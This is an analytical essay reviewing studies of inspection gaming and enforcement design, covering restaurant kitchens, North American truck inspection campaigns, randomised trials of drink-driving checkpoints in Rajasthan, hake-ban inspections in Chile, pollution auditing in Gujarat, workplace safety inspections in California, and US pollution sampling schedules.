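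Makofske also found a larger increase in severity-weighted violations among kitchens that declined a grade at the first on-site visit, and interpreted refusal as a sign that the inspection had surprised the manager. But a manager who can see that the kitchen is dirty has good reason to refuse a grade, regardless of why it is dirty. The drop in violations during video inspections is therefore stronger evidence of gaming than the later rise is of relaxed effort.

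The kitchens responded very differently. Severity-weighted violations rose by 46 per cent in higher-risk kitchens that had at least one bad inspection in 2018 (the equivalent of two serious and two minor violations). Kitchens with a spotless 2018 record showed no clear change, perhaps because their managers had their own reasons to keep them clean. Makofske proposes inspecting lower-risk establishments less often after two clean results in a row and giving higher-risk kitchens an extra inspection after a bad result. The county appears to have enough inspections to do this. However, his work on Las Vegas suggests a problem with such a rule, because a restaurant may get a bad result when it had no warning of its inspection and its neighbours did.

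### Violations and illness

The studies from Las Vegas, Los Angeles, Florida and Maricopa County all count violations that inspectors recorded. The same count determines grades and penalties, so it is not an independent measurement. Comparing surprise inspections with expected ones can show that the record is too favourable, but not how many people became ill as a result. The Las Vegas health district defines critical violations as those directly related to protecting the public from foodborne illness or injury, which makes harm plausible, but a missed handwash and a tray of chicken left warm all afternoon may each count as one.

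Illness is much harder to trace to a kitchen than a violation is. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates that 48 million Americans have a foodborne illness each year. Makofske notes that a specific pathogen can be identified as the cause in only about 9.4 million of these cases. Between 2017 and 2019, 25 state and local health departments voluntarily reported 800 outbreaks involving restaurants and other retail food establishments to the CDC, according to figures Makofske cites. With so few recorded outbreaks, a comparison of several hundred kitchens could easily miss a real change in illness.

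A more promising approach would be to compare countywide hospital admissions for food poisoning before and after counties changed how they inspect, using similar counties that didn't as a control. Admissions would be an independent measure, but the researcher would still have to account for people who ate at home or in another county, and for doctors who test more patients in some places than in others.

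## Truck inspection campaigns in North America

Truck owners who expect an inspection can prepare their trucks or keep them off the road. Inspectors across North America announce the dates of most of their big inspection drives months ahead, so truckers have plenty of time to arrange those days off. Two studies of American trucking appear to conflict on the effects of inspections. In one, maintenance improves slightly in the weeks around an announced drive. In the other, trucks crash more often after an inspection.

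### The yearly drives

The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), which oversees inspection standards in the United States, Canada and Mexico, organises these campaigns. The best known, International Roadcheck, lasts three days. Inspectors mainly use a procedure that Land Line's *ELD tampering focus of CVSA Roadcheck* (2026) describes as having 37 steps, covering both driver and vehicle. If they find a critical defect, they put the truck "out of service", meaning it may not move until the defect is repaired.

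The CVSA also announces Brake Safety Week, in late summer, and Operation Safe Driver, which focuses more on how people drive cars around trucks. It holds Brake Safety Day in spring without warning. A hazardous materials campaign is also unannounced, and inspectors carried out 4,629 inspections over five days in 2025, according to Overdrive's *Unannounced hazmat inspection blitz puts 600 out of service* (2025).

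An announced drive has a published focus, though inspectors can still cite any other violation. Roadcheck on 12–14 May 2026 focused on badly secured cargo and on tampering with the electronic devices that log drivers' hours. Overdrive's *Brakes, tires, no medical card among top Roadcheck violations* reports that inspectors put 23.5 per cent of the 44,047 vehicles they examined out of service, and 6 per cent of the 53,271 drivers. Brakes accounted for 39 per cent of the out-of-service violations on vehicles, tyres for 21 per cent and cargo for only 12 per cent. Log tampering accounted for 3.7 per cent of the out-of-service violations for drivers.

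Truckers may have tied down their loads because of the announcement, but bad brakes may also just be more common than loose cargo. The result was very different in 2018, when Roadcheck focused on drivers' hours and 43.7 per cent of the drivers put out of service had broken the hours rules, according to FreightWaves' *Truckers report closed scale houses, light enforcement during Roadcheck blitz* (2019). To find out whether a focus changes anything, a researcher would have to compare results for the same item in years when it was and wasn't the focus.

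Log tampering is a clear case of gaming. Some drivers call an overseas office, which remotely alters the device's records so that the log shows no violations. An inspector who reads the log then sees a rested driver, even if the driver is tired. Even an accurate log doesn't show every kind of violation. Criminologists have proposed that people who can no longer break one rule may break another, and Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) applied this idea to electronic logging in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*.

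### Announced and unannounced results

In 2019, inspectors put 13.5 per cent of 34,320 trucks out of service during the announced Brake Safety Week. The rate was 16.1 per cent in a smaller, unannounced check that May and 14.2 per cent in the previous year's brake week. FreightWaves' *Brake violations decline during latest inspection blitz* (2019) took these figures as a sign that truckers were maintaining their brakes better.

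The gap could also arise without any repairs. Suppose 161 of every 1,000 trucks have faulty brakes, as in the surprise check. If owners keep 30 of the faulty trucks off the road during the announced week, inspectors will find 131 among the remaining 970, or 13.5 per cent. Some owners of sound trucks also take the week off, so more trucks would have to be absent to produce the same rate. If half of the absent trucks had faulty brakes, about 7 per cent of all trucks would have to be absent.

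Inspectors also select trucks for visible defects and bad records rather than at random. When they stop many more trucks than usual, they probably include more that give no cause for suspicion. Some fleets welcome inspection. John Seidl, a former federal investigator, told the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking that a well-prepared fleet can improve its safety score by being inspected during the campaign. The out-of-service rate also differed by country in the 2019 brake week, at 13.6 per cent in the United States and 11.5 per cent in Canada. Results of the surprise check vary from year to year. On Brake Safety Day in April 2026, inspectors put 574 of 4,021 vehicles out of service, according to Truckers News' *574 vehicles placed out of service during one-day brake inspection blitz* (2026). That is 14.3 per cent, almost the same as in the announced week of 2018.

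### Truckers who stay at home

Andrew Balthrop and Alex Scott compared announced and unannounced inspection drives in *How do trucking companies respond to announced versus unannounced safety crackdowns?* (Balthrop, 2023), using nearly 10 million inspections from 2012 to 2016. Small firms tended to avoid the announced drives, while firms that could comply cheaply and could not easily avoid inspection improved their compliance before and during them. Unannounced drives did not change compliance or avoidance.

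Gordon's *Many Truckers Will Stay Home During This Week's Inspection Blitz* (2022), a summary from Balthrop's university, reports that 14 to 16 per cent of single-truck carriers stay at home. Trucknews' *Announced truck inspection blitzes make lasting gains, researchers say* quotes about 5 per cent from the 2021 working paper, and Balthrop also gave 5 per cent in an interview for FreightWaves' *The 'ingenious strategy' behind most truckers' least favorite week of the year*. The figures may differ because they come from successive versions of the study. A parked truck leaves no inspection record, so the researchers had to infer absence from who turned up. Surprise drives are a useful comparison because inspectors also work harder on those days, but truckers have no reason to stay away.

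Avoidance is weaker among fleets of a few trucks and practically disappears in fleets of a hundred. Older trucks are also more likely to be kept off the road during the drive. They cost more to maintain and are more likely to have defects, so an announced drive probably misses some of the trucks that most need inspecting. Some truckers who stay home have nothing to hide, however. An inspection takes about half an hour, and one trucker quoted by Gordon described the drive as "annual time off for me".

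Large fleets prepare for Roadcheck because they can expect inspections and cannot stop work to avoid them. By Balthrop's rough figures, Roadcheck involves about 20,000 inspections a day, and between one and three million trucks are on the road. If there are two million, each truck has a 1 per cent chance of inspection per day. The owner of a single truck therefore has about a 3 per cent chance of inspection over the three days, while a fleet of 1,000 trucks can expect about 30 inspections.

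Violations of the maintenance rules were 1.8 per cent lower from about a month before an announced drive to about a month after it. When the drive was aimed at drivers, their violations were 1.2 per cent lower for only two weeks. The difference makes sense because a new brake lining lasts for months, whereas a driver can go back to working illegal hours the day after the drive. Truckers parking for three days cannot account for improvements several weeks earlier or later, so these figures are better evidence of real repairs than a low out-of-service rate during the drive.

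The effect does spill over to unchecked times, but it is small. FreightWaves cites federal data in which brake problems were a major factor in 29 per cent of truck crashes. If those crashes fell in proportion to maintenance violations, total truck crashes would drop by about half a per cent for two months. Balthrop and Scott found a 1.8 per cent fall in violations, which does not show that crashes fell by the same amount.

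### The case for announcing

Balthrop and Scott still support announcing most inspection campaigns. The largest 1 per cent of carriers drove 59 per cent of all truck miles in 2016, so a modest improvement in big fleets may matter more than many small carriers staying off the road. Ordinary inspections are also too rare to deter many truckers. Balthrop estimates two million a year for three or four million trucks, and some truckers go years without one. As in Lazear's model of light enforcement, concentrated, announced checks can deter people whom scattered checks would not. They also secure some compliance without many fines, which matters to an industry that already complains of too much regulation.

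Balthrop also thinks Roadcheck is worth its cost. A private inspection costs about $120, so 60,000 of them would cost roughly $7 million. He rounded this to the order of $10 million, about the value economists place on one life, and concluded that the drive would pay for itself by saving a couple of lives. He had no good figures for what firms spend on repairs or lose through delays, and he did not measure how many lives the drive saves.

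The case for announcing inspection drives is weakest in its comparison with surprise drives. Nobody can prepare for a surprise drive, so it cannot produce a month of early repairs. It could lead to improvement afterwards, but Brake Safety Day lasts only one day and in 2026 involved less than a tenth as many inspections as Roadcheck, so its effect might well be too small to see in national figures. A three-day surprise Roadcheck would catch the old trucks that now stay at home, and word of it would spread among drivers. Balthrop and Scott's data cannot show whether that would prevent more crashes than the repairs prompted by an announcement.

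Announcing a campaign can also work only if truckers believe inspections will actually increase. During Roadcheck in 2019, one trucker told FreightWaves that most of the weigh stations he passed were closed, and a trade association described the week in California as "business as usual". Truckers who see this have less reason to prepare for the next campaign.

### Crashes after an inspection

Truck inspections are meant to improve safety, which crash records measure more directly than violations do. In *Do Safety Inspections Improve Safety?*, Liang (2023) used truck identification numbers to link American inspection and crash records from 1996 to 2018. The inspection records cover 23 million trucks. The study does not seem to have been published in a journal, and Liang's page at Peking University lists it as a working paper.

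Liang focused on fixed weigh stations, which trucks must enter when the stations are open unless they have permission to bypass them. Inspectors weigh every truck that enters but select only some for a full inspection. For each inspection, Liang compared the truck's crashes in the 14 days before the inspection with its crashes in the 14 days beginning with the inspection. Comparing each truck with itself removes the effect of lasting differences between trucks. Liang excluded trucks that inspectors had put out of service (about 20 per cent). Liang also excluded trucks inspected within 18 hours after a crash, because police often call an inspector to a crash.

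The crash rate immediately rose by 2.84 per 100,000 trucks a day and stayed high for the whole fortnight. Liang reports a 44.6 per cent increase, measured against the 28-day average of 6.37. Measured against the rate before the inspection, which must have been about 4.95, the increase is about 57 per cent.

For a placebo test, Liang took about 205,000 of the trucks and moved their inspections to random dates between each truck's first and last real inspection. Across 500 repetitions, the average change in crashes after these false inspections was close to zero, and the increase after real inspections was far outside the range of the placebo results. This shows that the statistical method does not produce an increase by itself. The test cannot rule out other differences between real inspection days and random days, one of which is important.

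### Trucks that were in the repair shop

A truck has to be on the road to be inspected. If it had a bad crash ten days earlier, it may still be in a repair shop or have been scrapped, so it is not inspected and its crash does not appear in the "before" period. A crash ten days after an inspection always counts, so crashes would seem to increase after inspections even if nobody drove differently.

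Liang considered this problem, repeated the analysis with only crashes that caused no injuries or deaths, and found a similar increase of 45.6 per cent. But the federal files include a crash only if somebody died, somebody needed immediate medical treatment elsewhere, or a vehicle had to be towed away. Crashes without injuries or deaths are therefore in the files only because a vehicle was towed, so many of the trucks in this test were probably off the road too.

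The last column, calculated from Liang's figures, gives the share of crashes that would have to keep the truck off the road for more than two weeks if long repairs were to produce the whole increase.

| Type of crash | Before inspection | After inspection | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, per 100,000 trucks a day | 4.95 | 7.79 | 36% |
| Several moving vehicles, per 100,000 a day | 3.5 | 4.7 | 25% |
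| Only the truck, per 100,000 a day | 1.4 | 3.0 | 54% |
| Fatal, total per two days | 15 | 52 | 71% |

Liang interprets the larger increase in crashes involving only the truck as a sign of careless driving, since no other driver could have caused them. But these crashes include rollovers and trucks leaving the road, which are also more likely to wreck the truck. Fatal crashes, which should disable trucks most often, increased the most, so the pattern is also consistent with long repairs.

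Short repairs are a less likely explanation. If most trucks returned within a few days, the crash rate should have dipped as the inspection approached, and Liang found no such dip. Texas records are also more consistent with a change in driving. Crashes in which the truck driver had committed a violation rose by about three quarters after inspections, while those that were not the truck's fault did not clearly increase. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

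A longer analysis, by month, used only inspections at least a year after a truck's first inspection and at least two years before its last. Every truck was therefore still in service at the end, so the analysis excluded trucks destroyed in crashes. Crashes were most frequent in the first two months and returned to normal after a year. The total increase was 0.00103 crashes per inspection, only about 5 per cent of the crashes such trucks would normally have in a year. A steady decline from 45 per cent to zero would have averaged more than 20 per cent. Wrecked trucks may therefore account for much of the increase in the two-week analysis, though the remaining 5 per cent could well be a real change in behaviour.

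### The chance of a second inspection

Liang attributes the increase to a fall in the risk of inspection. Inspectors avoid repeating each other's work, and a truck that passes a thorough inspection without a critical violation can receive a CVSA decal, which generally exempts it from another inspection for three months. Drivers who know this may skip their own checks or drive faster. As evidence, Liang reports that inspectors recheck only 1.3 per cent of trucks within a week, 8.9 per cent within 13 weeks and 19.9 per cent within a year, and compares the 1.3 per cent with a risk of more than 15 per cent before the inspection. Those two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers one week and the second many months. This table therefore gives weekly averages for both.

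| Time since inspection | Trucks rechecked in this period | Average per week |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Weeks 2–13 | 7.6% | 0.6% |
| Weeks 14–52 | 11.0% | 0.3% |

The weekly chance of another inspection is highest just after an inspection, so the figures do not show the sharp drop that Liang's explanation requires. They do not refute the explanation either, because busy trucks pass more weigh stations and get rechecked sooner, which could hide a fall in the risk for each individual truck.

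Differences between states offer more support. Crashes rose by 52 per cent after an inspection in states where drivers could easily predict inspection days, but fell by 6 per cent in the least predictable states. The increase was also smaller where inspectors more often picked recently checked trucks. It was 25 per cent where the average gap between inspections was under a month and 64 per cent where it was over a year. Repairs alone seem unlikely to explain these differences. But states also differ in their roads, traffic and trucks, and the 6 per cent fall comes from applying a straight-line formula to a case more than five standard deviations from the average.

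Drivers may also become careless because passing an inspection convinces them that the truck is safe. Liang could not separate this effect from a response to the lower risk of inspection. Hurrying to make up lost time is a less likely explanation, because the increase lasted two weeks and was similar after short and long inspections.

Research on nursing homes supports the idea that people relax after an inspection. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, found that American nursing homes made less effort just after an inspection and more as the next one approached, and that patients' survival followed the same pattern. Unlike a truck, a nursing home is not taken away for repairs after an inspection, so the main doubt about the truck study does not apply.

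### Whether the two studies conflict

Balthrop and Scott measured violations across the industry in the weeks around an inspection campaign, while Liang measured crashes by trucks that had just been inspected. Roadcheck reaches only about 2 per cent of American trucks, and inspectors recheck only 4 per cent of trucks within a month, so the national violation figures would hardly change if drivers relaxed after being inspected. A large fleet can repair its brakes because Roadcheck is coming, and one of its drivers can still become careless after passing.

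The policies the studies recommend are also compatible. The CVSA could keep announcing the week of the drive but let inspectors choose trucks at random, including recently inspected ones. The decals undermine random selection because a driver who receives one knows that another vehicle inspection is unlikely for three months. Inspectors gave out 17,680 decals during Roadcheck in 2026.

Liang's study does not show that inspections do more harm than good. Its estimate of 1,803 additional crashes a year, costing $1.6 billion, comes from comparing drivers' behaviour before and after an inspection in a country that already has inspections. Without inspections, the trucks that inspectors now put out of service would stay on the road. According to an estimate from the federal regulator's own model, cited by the National Academies, roadside inspections prevented 12,667 crashes in 2003. Both figures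 could be right, although the regulator's depends on its model and Liang's on the assumption that repairs do not distort the comparison.

A better comparison would be between inspected trucks and those that inspectors weigh and then wave through. Both groups are on the road on the same day, so neither would include trucks in repair. Liang could not do this because the federal files record only inspected trucks. If a weigh station chose trucks for inspection at random and recorded the identifying numbers of those it let go, a later difference in crashes between the two groups could be attributed to the inspection.

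## Randomised trials of inspections in India, Chile and California

Inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, so the places they visit already differ from the places they skip. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets an inspection, or which kind. With enough participants, the groups start out alike, so any later difference between them probably comes from the inspections. Researchers have run such trials with the police in Rajasthan, the fisheries service in Chile and the environmental regulator in Gujarat. In California, safety inspectors themselves chose some workplaces at random, which allowed a similar comparison.

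### Drunk drivers in Rajasthan

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of running drink-driving checkpoints in the Indian state of Rajasthan, where police had hardly ever checked drivers for alcohol before. The trial covered 223 police stations, 40 in 2010 and 183 in 2011. Each police chief first ranked the three best places in the area to catch drunk drivers. The researchers then randomly assigned 75 stations to hold every checkpoint at the top-ranked place, on the day of the week the chief thought best. Another 72 stations moved their checkpoints among all three places on random days, and 76 ran no campaign. Checkpoints ran from seven to ten in the evening. The researchers also randomised the length of each campaign, between one and one and a half months in 2010 and between two and three months in 2011, and in 2011 they randomised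 whether a station held one, two or three checkpoints a week.

The main outcome was the number of road accidents anywhere in a police station's area, including on roads without checkpoints. Drivers could not distort this figure. The police both ran the campaign and kept the accident records, so the figure was not fully independent. But officers at fixed and rotating checkpoints had similar reasons to omit accidents, so the comparison between those two groups is fairly reliable.

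Rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 35 per cent and night deaths by 36 per cent, although the evidence on deaths is weaker. Fixed checkpoints had no statistically significant effect on either. Across both kinds of station, accidents fell by 17 per cent and deaths by 25 per cent, but the paper's abstract attributes these averages to rotation alone. The 35 per cent applies to checkpoints run by a station's own officers, while the averages also include special teams from the district reserve. On the same basis as the averages, accidents fell by about 30 per cent with rotating checkpoints and 4 per cent with fixed ones. Control stations averaged only about one night accident a month, so the estimate for fixed checkpoints is imprecise and doesn't rule out some benefit. The difference between the two methods is statistically clear for accidents but not for deaths.

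Arrest counts were a misleading measure of drunk driving. At fixed checkpoints, the number of drunk drivers caught per night fell by about 0.1 with each week of the campaign, a large decline given an average of only 1.3. At rotating checkpoints, it hardly changed. A police chief who looked only at arrests could have concluded that the fixed checkpoints were reducing drunk driving, when drivers had probably learned to avoid them.

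It is less clear where those drivers went. In the week after the campaign, the researchers asked every station to hold one checkpoint at its second-ranked place. Police there caught 63 per cent fewer drunk drivers in the areas with rotating checkpoints than in the control areas. In the areas with fixed checkpoints, where police had not checked that road before, they caught 32 per cent fewer, though this could be due to chance. So drivers had not simply moved from the first road to the second. Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model of learning in which drivers who meet police on the first road also expect them on the second, but soon try the third. The model fits the results, but the published traffic counts for these areas cover only the first two roads, so the move to the third is an inference.

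Some drivers may also have changed when they drove. Daytime accidents rose slightly where checkpoints rotated. The rise could easily be due to chance, but if it was real, it cancelled nearly half of the nighttime improvement.

At the rotating stations, night accidents stayed low for the 90 days after the campaign. Banerjee and colleagues used their model to work out how the police should use 20 checkpoints over four months:

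- If drivers have never experienced a campaign, the police should spread the checkpoints over 100 days and hold 12 of the 20 away from the favourite road. Drunk driving then falls by 67 per cent.
- If the police also announce that the campaign has begun, without naming the places, it falls by 72 per cent.
- If drivers know from long experience how the police operate, a burst of 20 days with 90 per cent of checkpoints on the favourite road works best, and drunk driving falls by 97 per cent.

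The exact percentages are unreliable because some of the model's inputs are very uncertain. For example, the estimated cost to a driver of meeting a checkpoint has a standard error almost as large as the estimate. The simulations are still useful for separating the decision to announce a drive from the decision to reveal its locations. The police can announce a drive, as the organisers of most truck campaigns do, and keep the locations secret.

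### Hidden fish in Chile

Chile bans catching and selling Pacific hake every September, when the fish breeds. Most consumers buy it at street markets run by groups of stallholders, called circuits, that move between neighbourhoods on set days of the week. For the 2015 ban, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak arranged a trial with the national fisheries service in all 106 circuits of Chile's five central regions outside the city of Santiago, which they reported in *Slippery Fish* (2022).

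The researchers selected 83 circuits at random for inspection. In 39, inspectors followed a regular weekly schedule, and in the other 44 they varied the days. The researchers also randomly assigned each circuit one or two visits a week. A seller caught with illegal hake lost the fish and paid a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings. In a separate part of the trial, the fisheries service sent letters and distributed flyers and posters in randomly chosen neighbourhoods, asking consumers to respect the ban.

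To find out what was really on sale, the researchers sent mystery shoppers, most of them women in their forties, on about 900 visits to stalls during September. The shoppers asked to buy hake even when none was on display. The researchers did not tell the government which stalls had sold it. Sellers did not know about the shoppers and had no reason to hide fish from a customer, so the visits provided an independent measure of whether hake was available.

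Sales fell sharply during the month even in circuits with neither inspections nor a consumer campaign. Inspections reduced the share of stalls displaying fresh hake by a further 17.8 percentage points, and the consumer campaign reduced it by 13.3. When the researchers also counted hidden and supposedly frozen hake, the effect of inspections shrank to 13.0 points and was no longer statistically significant, while the effect of the consumer campaign was almost unchanged at 13.1. The two measures reduced total sales about equally, but counting only the fish on display would have made inspections look clearly better.

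Sellers had two main ways of deceiving inspectors. Some kept the hake in a cooler behind their price board. Others put it on ice and said it had been frozen since August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake in September was also illegal, but inspectors were much less likely to fine people for it. Many sellers assured the mystery shoppers that their "frozen" fish was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to offer "frozen" fish.

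In the inspected circuits, 3.2 per cent of sellers hid hake and 7.2 per cent sold it as frozen. No sellers did either in uninspected circuits more than ten kilometres from an inspected one. Both practices became more common as sellers gained experience. By the end of the month, nearly 70 per cent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits were hiding it or selling it as frozen, and after a fourth visit almost all of them were. These last figures are high partly because other sellers had stopped selling hake, leaving the more determined ones. Six months later, when sales were legal, the shoppers found no stalls hiding their fish.

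Sellers also took advantage of regular schedules. If inspectors always came to the Tuesday market, a seller could leave the hake at home on Tuesday and sell it at the Friday market. Sellers offered more hake at markets where inspectors had not visited them, although this evidence is weaker because the fisheries service chose which markets within a circuit to inspect.

The table shows each approach's effect on all hake sales, whether the fish was visible, hidden or frozen. The ranges are based on the paper's standard errors, and a negative number means that sales may have risen.

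| Approach | Reduction in stalls selling hake (percentage points) | Approximate 95% range | Cost per hake saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable inspections | 19.2 | 1 to 38 | $4.51 |
| Predictable inspections | 6.0 | −10 to 22 | $13.11 |
| One visit a week | 16.2 | −1 to 34 | $4.13 |
| Two visits a week | 7.0 | −12 to 26 | $17.79 |
| Consumer campaign | 13.1 | −1 to 28 | $4.98 |

Unpredictable inspections worked better than predictable ones, and the difference was statistically significant. They added only 10 per cent to the total cost, and most of the increase came from keeping inspectors on call for longer.

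Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also conclude that frequent inspections backfired because each visit gave sellers another chance to learn what inspectors overlooked. The growth of hiding and freezing makes this plausible, but the trial does not establish it. If frequency made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one found between sellers visited once and twice a week would still occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. In their simulations, frequent inspection is less effective for a while but more effective in the long run, once sellers have learned all they can. The safer conclusion is that the second weekly visit nearly doubled the cost without any sign of a benefit during that month.

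The trial did not measure fish stocks. Fishermen who supplied inspected circuits were 24 percentage points more likely than other fishermen to say they had earned less than in the previous September. This suggests that the inspections affected fishermen as well as sellers, though the fishermen were recalling their earnings almost a year later. The government decided to expand the consumer campaign. Sellers had not responded to the campaign by hiding fish, since they gain nothing by hiding it from potential buyers. The campaign was also easier to repeat than inspections, which officials would have had to keep adjusting as sellers found new ways to evade them.

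### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Drivers in Rajasthan and fish sellers in Chile evaded inspectors, but in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors themselves reported false results. Industrial plants hired these private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. In a two-year trial, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true level was usually higher.

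Readings may cluster just below a limit because auditors invent numbers that only need to pass, or because plants spend just enough on pollution control to comply. To tell the two apart, somebody else has to measure the same chimney again. If the second set of readings is spread well above the limit, the first set was false.

For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random instead of letting the plants pick them, and the auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some of the plants. Auditors in this group reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants passed because of a false report. The plants also reduced their pollution, presumably because a bribe or a friendly auditor could no longer protect them from the regulator.

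A hypothetical example shows why the old system encouraged lying and why even a few repeat measurements can discourage it. Suppose an auditor has 50 clients who pay the same fee, and any client that fails an audit will hire someone else next year. A false report keeps one client, and the auditor risks nothing if nobody checks. Now suppose a second team repeats one in ten audits and the regulator bans any auditor it catches lying. A false report still keeps one client, but it carries a 10 per cent chance of losing all 50, an expected loss of five. If the regulator also assigns and pays the auditors, a false report no longer helps the auditor keep the client.

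A single repeat measurement proves little, because a plant's emissions change with its fuel and how hard it is running. A regulator would need to find the same auditor under-reporting emissions at several plants before it could justify a ban. Repeat measurements also lose their value if the second team has something to gain from agreeing with the first.

The researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so the trial shows that the package worked but not how much each change contributed. A government that adopted only central payment and still let plants choose their auditors might not get the same result. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief on how officials used the findings, the researchers promoted their recommendations to Indian government agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

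### More inspections in Gujarat

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues) also tested whether Gujarat's regulator simply needed to inspect more. The regulator doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants. It had to assign the extra inspections at random too, so that its officials could not send them to the plants they most suspected. Compliance with the pollution standards improved only slightly.

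The programme increased inspections and citations, the usual administrative measures of success, but the regulator found no more extreme polluters, meaning plants that emitted at least five times the legal limit. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a 2014 working paper by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports that plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking the standards. The regulator reserved costly penalties largely for extreme polluters, so for a plant moderately over the limit, a second inspection meant a second citation but little additional expense. In Lazear's model too, doubling the chance of a check has little effect when the fine is close to zero. The average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary inspection.

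When officials could choose which plants to inspect, they concentrated on those they expected to be dirtiest. These plants could receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. This estimate comes from a model fitted to the trial's results, since the trial did not compare equal numbers of chosen and random inspections. Still, there is good reason to think that the choice of plants mattered, because the many additional visits in the trial had so little effect.

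Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions, so officials may not have known which plants were dirtiest. The false audits in the earlier trial would have made this problem worse, since an official who receives only readings just below the limit cannot tell which plant to visit. Combining honest audits with letting officials choose which plants to inspect should therefore work better than either does alone, although neither trial tested the combination.

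Discretion over which plants to inspect has risks that the estimate does not resolve. A plant that expects no visit for more than a year may become a serious polluter without the regulator noticing. An official who decides which plants to visit can also take bribes for that decision. The regulator could limit both problems by choosing most targets itself and a small share at random. The random visits would find few extreme polluters, but they would show the regulator what it was missing at plants it did not target.

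### Workplace injuries in California

Random inspections were more successful in California. Safety inspectors often visit a workplace because somebody has been hurt there, which makes the visit's effect hard to judge. A factory with an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, even without an inspection. But inspected factories may still have more injuries than others because they were more dangerous to begin with. According to the *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), results can be highly inaccurate even after the usual statistical adjustments.

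*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied inspections that California's safety agency had assigned at random. It compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible for the draw but not selected. HealthDay's *Workplace Inspections Reduce Job Injuries and Related Costs* reported that the injury figures came from the workers' compensation system, which pays for treatment and lost wages.

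Levine (2012) testified to Congress that inspected workplaces had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on sales, credit ratings, employment, wages or business survival. With a sample of this size, they could have missed a small loss of jobs, but they saw no sign of the large loss that critics of safety regulation had predicted.

An employer might reduce the recorded number of injuries by discouraging workers from claiming. That would be easiest with sprains and small cuts, and losing those small claims would raise the average cost of the rest. Instead, the average cost fell by about 19 per cent, because total costs fell much more than the number of injuries did. The result therefore looks more like a real improvement in safety than a change in reporting. However, a few very expensive injuries can greatly affect total costs, so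 this evidence is not conclusive.

Compensation claims also cover injuries from every cause, including hazards that inspectors do not check. If employers had only moved effort from unchecked hazards to checked ones of equal importance, the total should not have fallen. Employers may still have shifted some effort this way, but the harm must have been smaller than the benefit of the checks. The figures cannot show whether unchecked hazards also became less dangerous.

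Injuries to workers cost a firm money, so employers in California had an incentive to fix hazards even without a fine. Polluters in Gujarat lacked this incentive because smoke mostly harms people outside the firm. A manager who learns from an inspector that a machine is dangerous may decide to buy a guard regardless of the fine. A plant owner probably already knows that the chimney emits too much smoke, and gains nothing by installing a filter unless the regulator imposes a penalty. The trials did not test this explanation, and the two places differ in many other ways, including the resources and powers of their inspectors.

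The federal safety agency's Site-Specific Targeting programme sent inspectors to workplaces with particularly high injury rates, typically two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. This directs visits to where there is more harm to prevent, but it also gives employers a reason to report fewer injuries, because the programme targets workplaces with high reported rates. Random selection in California created no such incentive, which is one reason to trust the injury figures there.

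### Random timing and informed choice

Random checks worked better in the Rajasthan and Chile trials, while the regulator's own choice of plants worked better in the second Gujarat trial. Drivers and fish sellers could move to another road or market, so it helped to keep them guessing about when and where a check would happen. Chemical plants cannot move, and some pollute far more than others, so the choice of which plants to inspect mattered more. An inspectorate can combine the two methods by using its knowledge to choose the targets and a random draw to choose the day. Rajasthan's rotating checkpoints worked much like this, since police chiefs picked the three places and the researchers randomised the visits among them.

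Inspectors' judgement about where to go adds more when a few plants cause most of the harm and inspectors can guess which ones. Random visits will usually miss those plants, but they will often do some good if most workplaces have a few hazards that are cheap to fix, as may have been true in California.

Adaptation is harder to assess because most of the evidence covers short periods. Fish sellers developed their tricks within four weeks, and the trial ended when the ban did. Banerjee and colleagues followed accidents for only three months after the checkpoints stopped. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite an earlier study of Indian nurses in which a scheme to punish absence worked well at first but had no effect after 18 months, because health officials had learned to undermine it. A regulator trying a new inspection method should therefore measure the outcome again after a year or two. It should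 not rely on its own inspectors' figures, because in Rajasthan, Chile and Gujarat the numbers that inspectors or auditors could see looked better than the outcome did.

Unannounced and well-targeted inspections also depend on honest reporting. An auditor who arrives without warning at the dirtiest plant in Gujarat can still report a false reading just below the limit if the plant is paying for the audit. Only the first Gujarat trial addressed this problem. It changed auditors' incentives without making inspections more frequent or harder to predict.

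## Pollution monitoring in the United States and China

In Gujarat, researchers needed a second team of technicians at the same chimney to show that an auditor's reading was false. Satellites now allow a similar check of official air readings across a whole district, and researchers have used them this way in the United States and China. Satellites measure pollution even when the official monitor is off, and neither the polluter nor the local government controls them.

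### One day in six

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the amount of particles in outdoor air and uses monitoring stations to decide which counties comply. Most stations collect the particles on a filter, which somebody has to remove and send to a laboratory. According to EPA figures from 1993, a station cost about $41,000 a year if it sampled every day and $21,000 if it sampled one day in six. Roughly 600 stations followed the cheaper schedule in the early 2000s. The EPA publishes each year's sampling dates in advance, so anybody can look up which days will count toward compliance.

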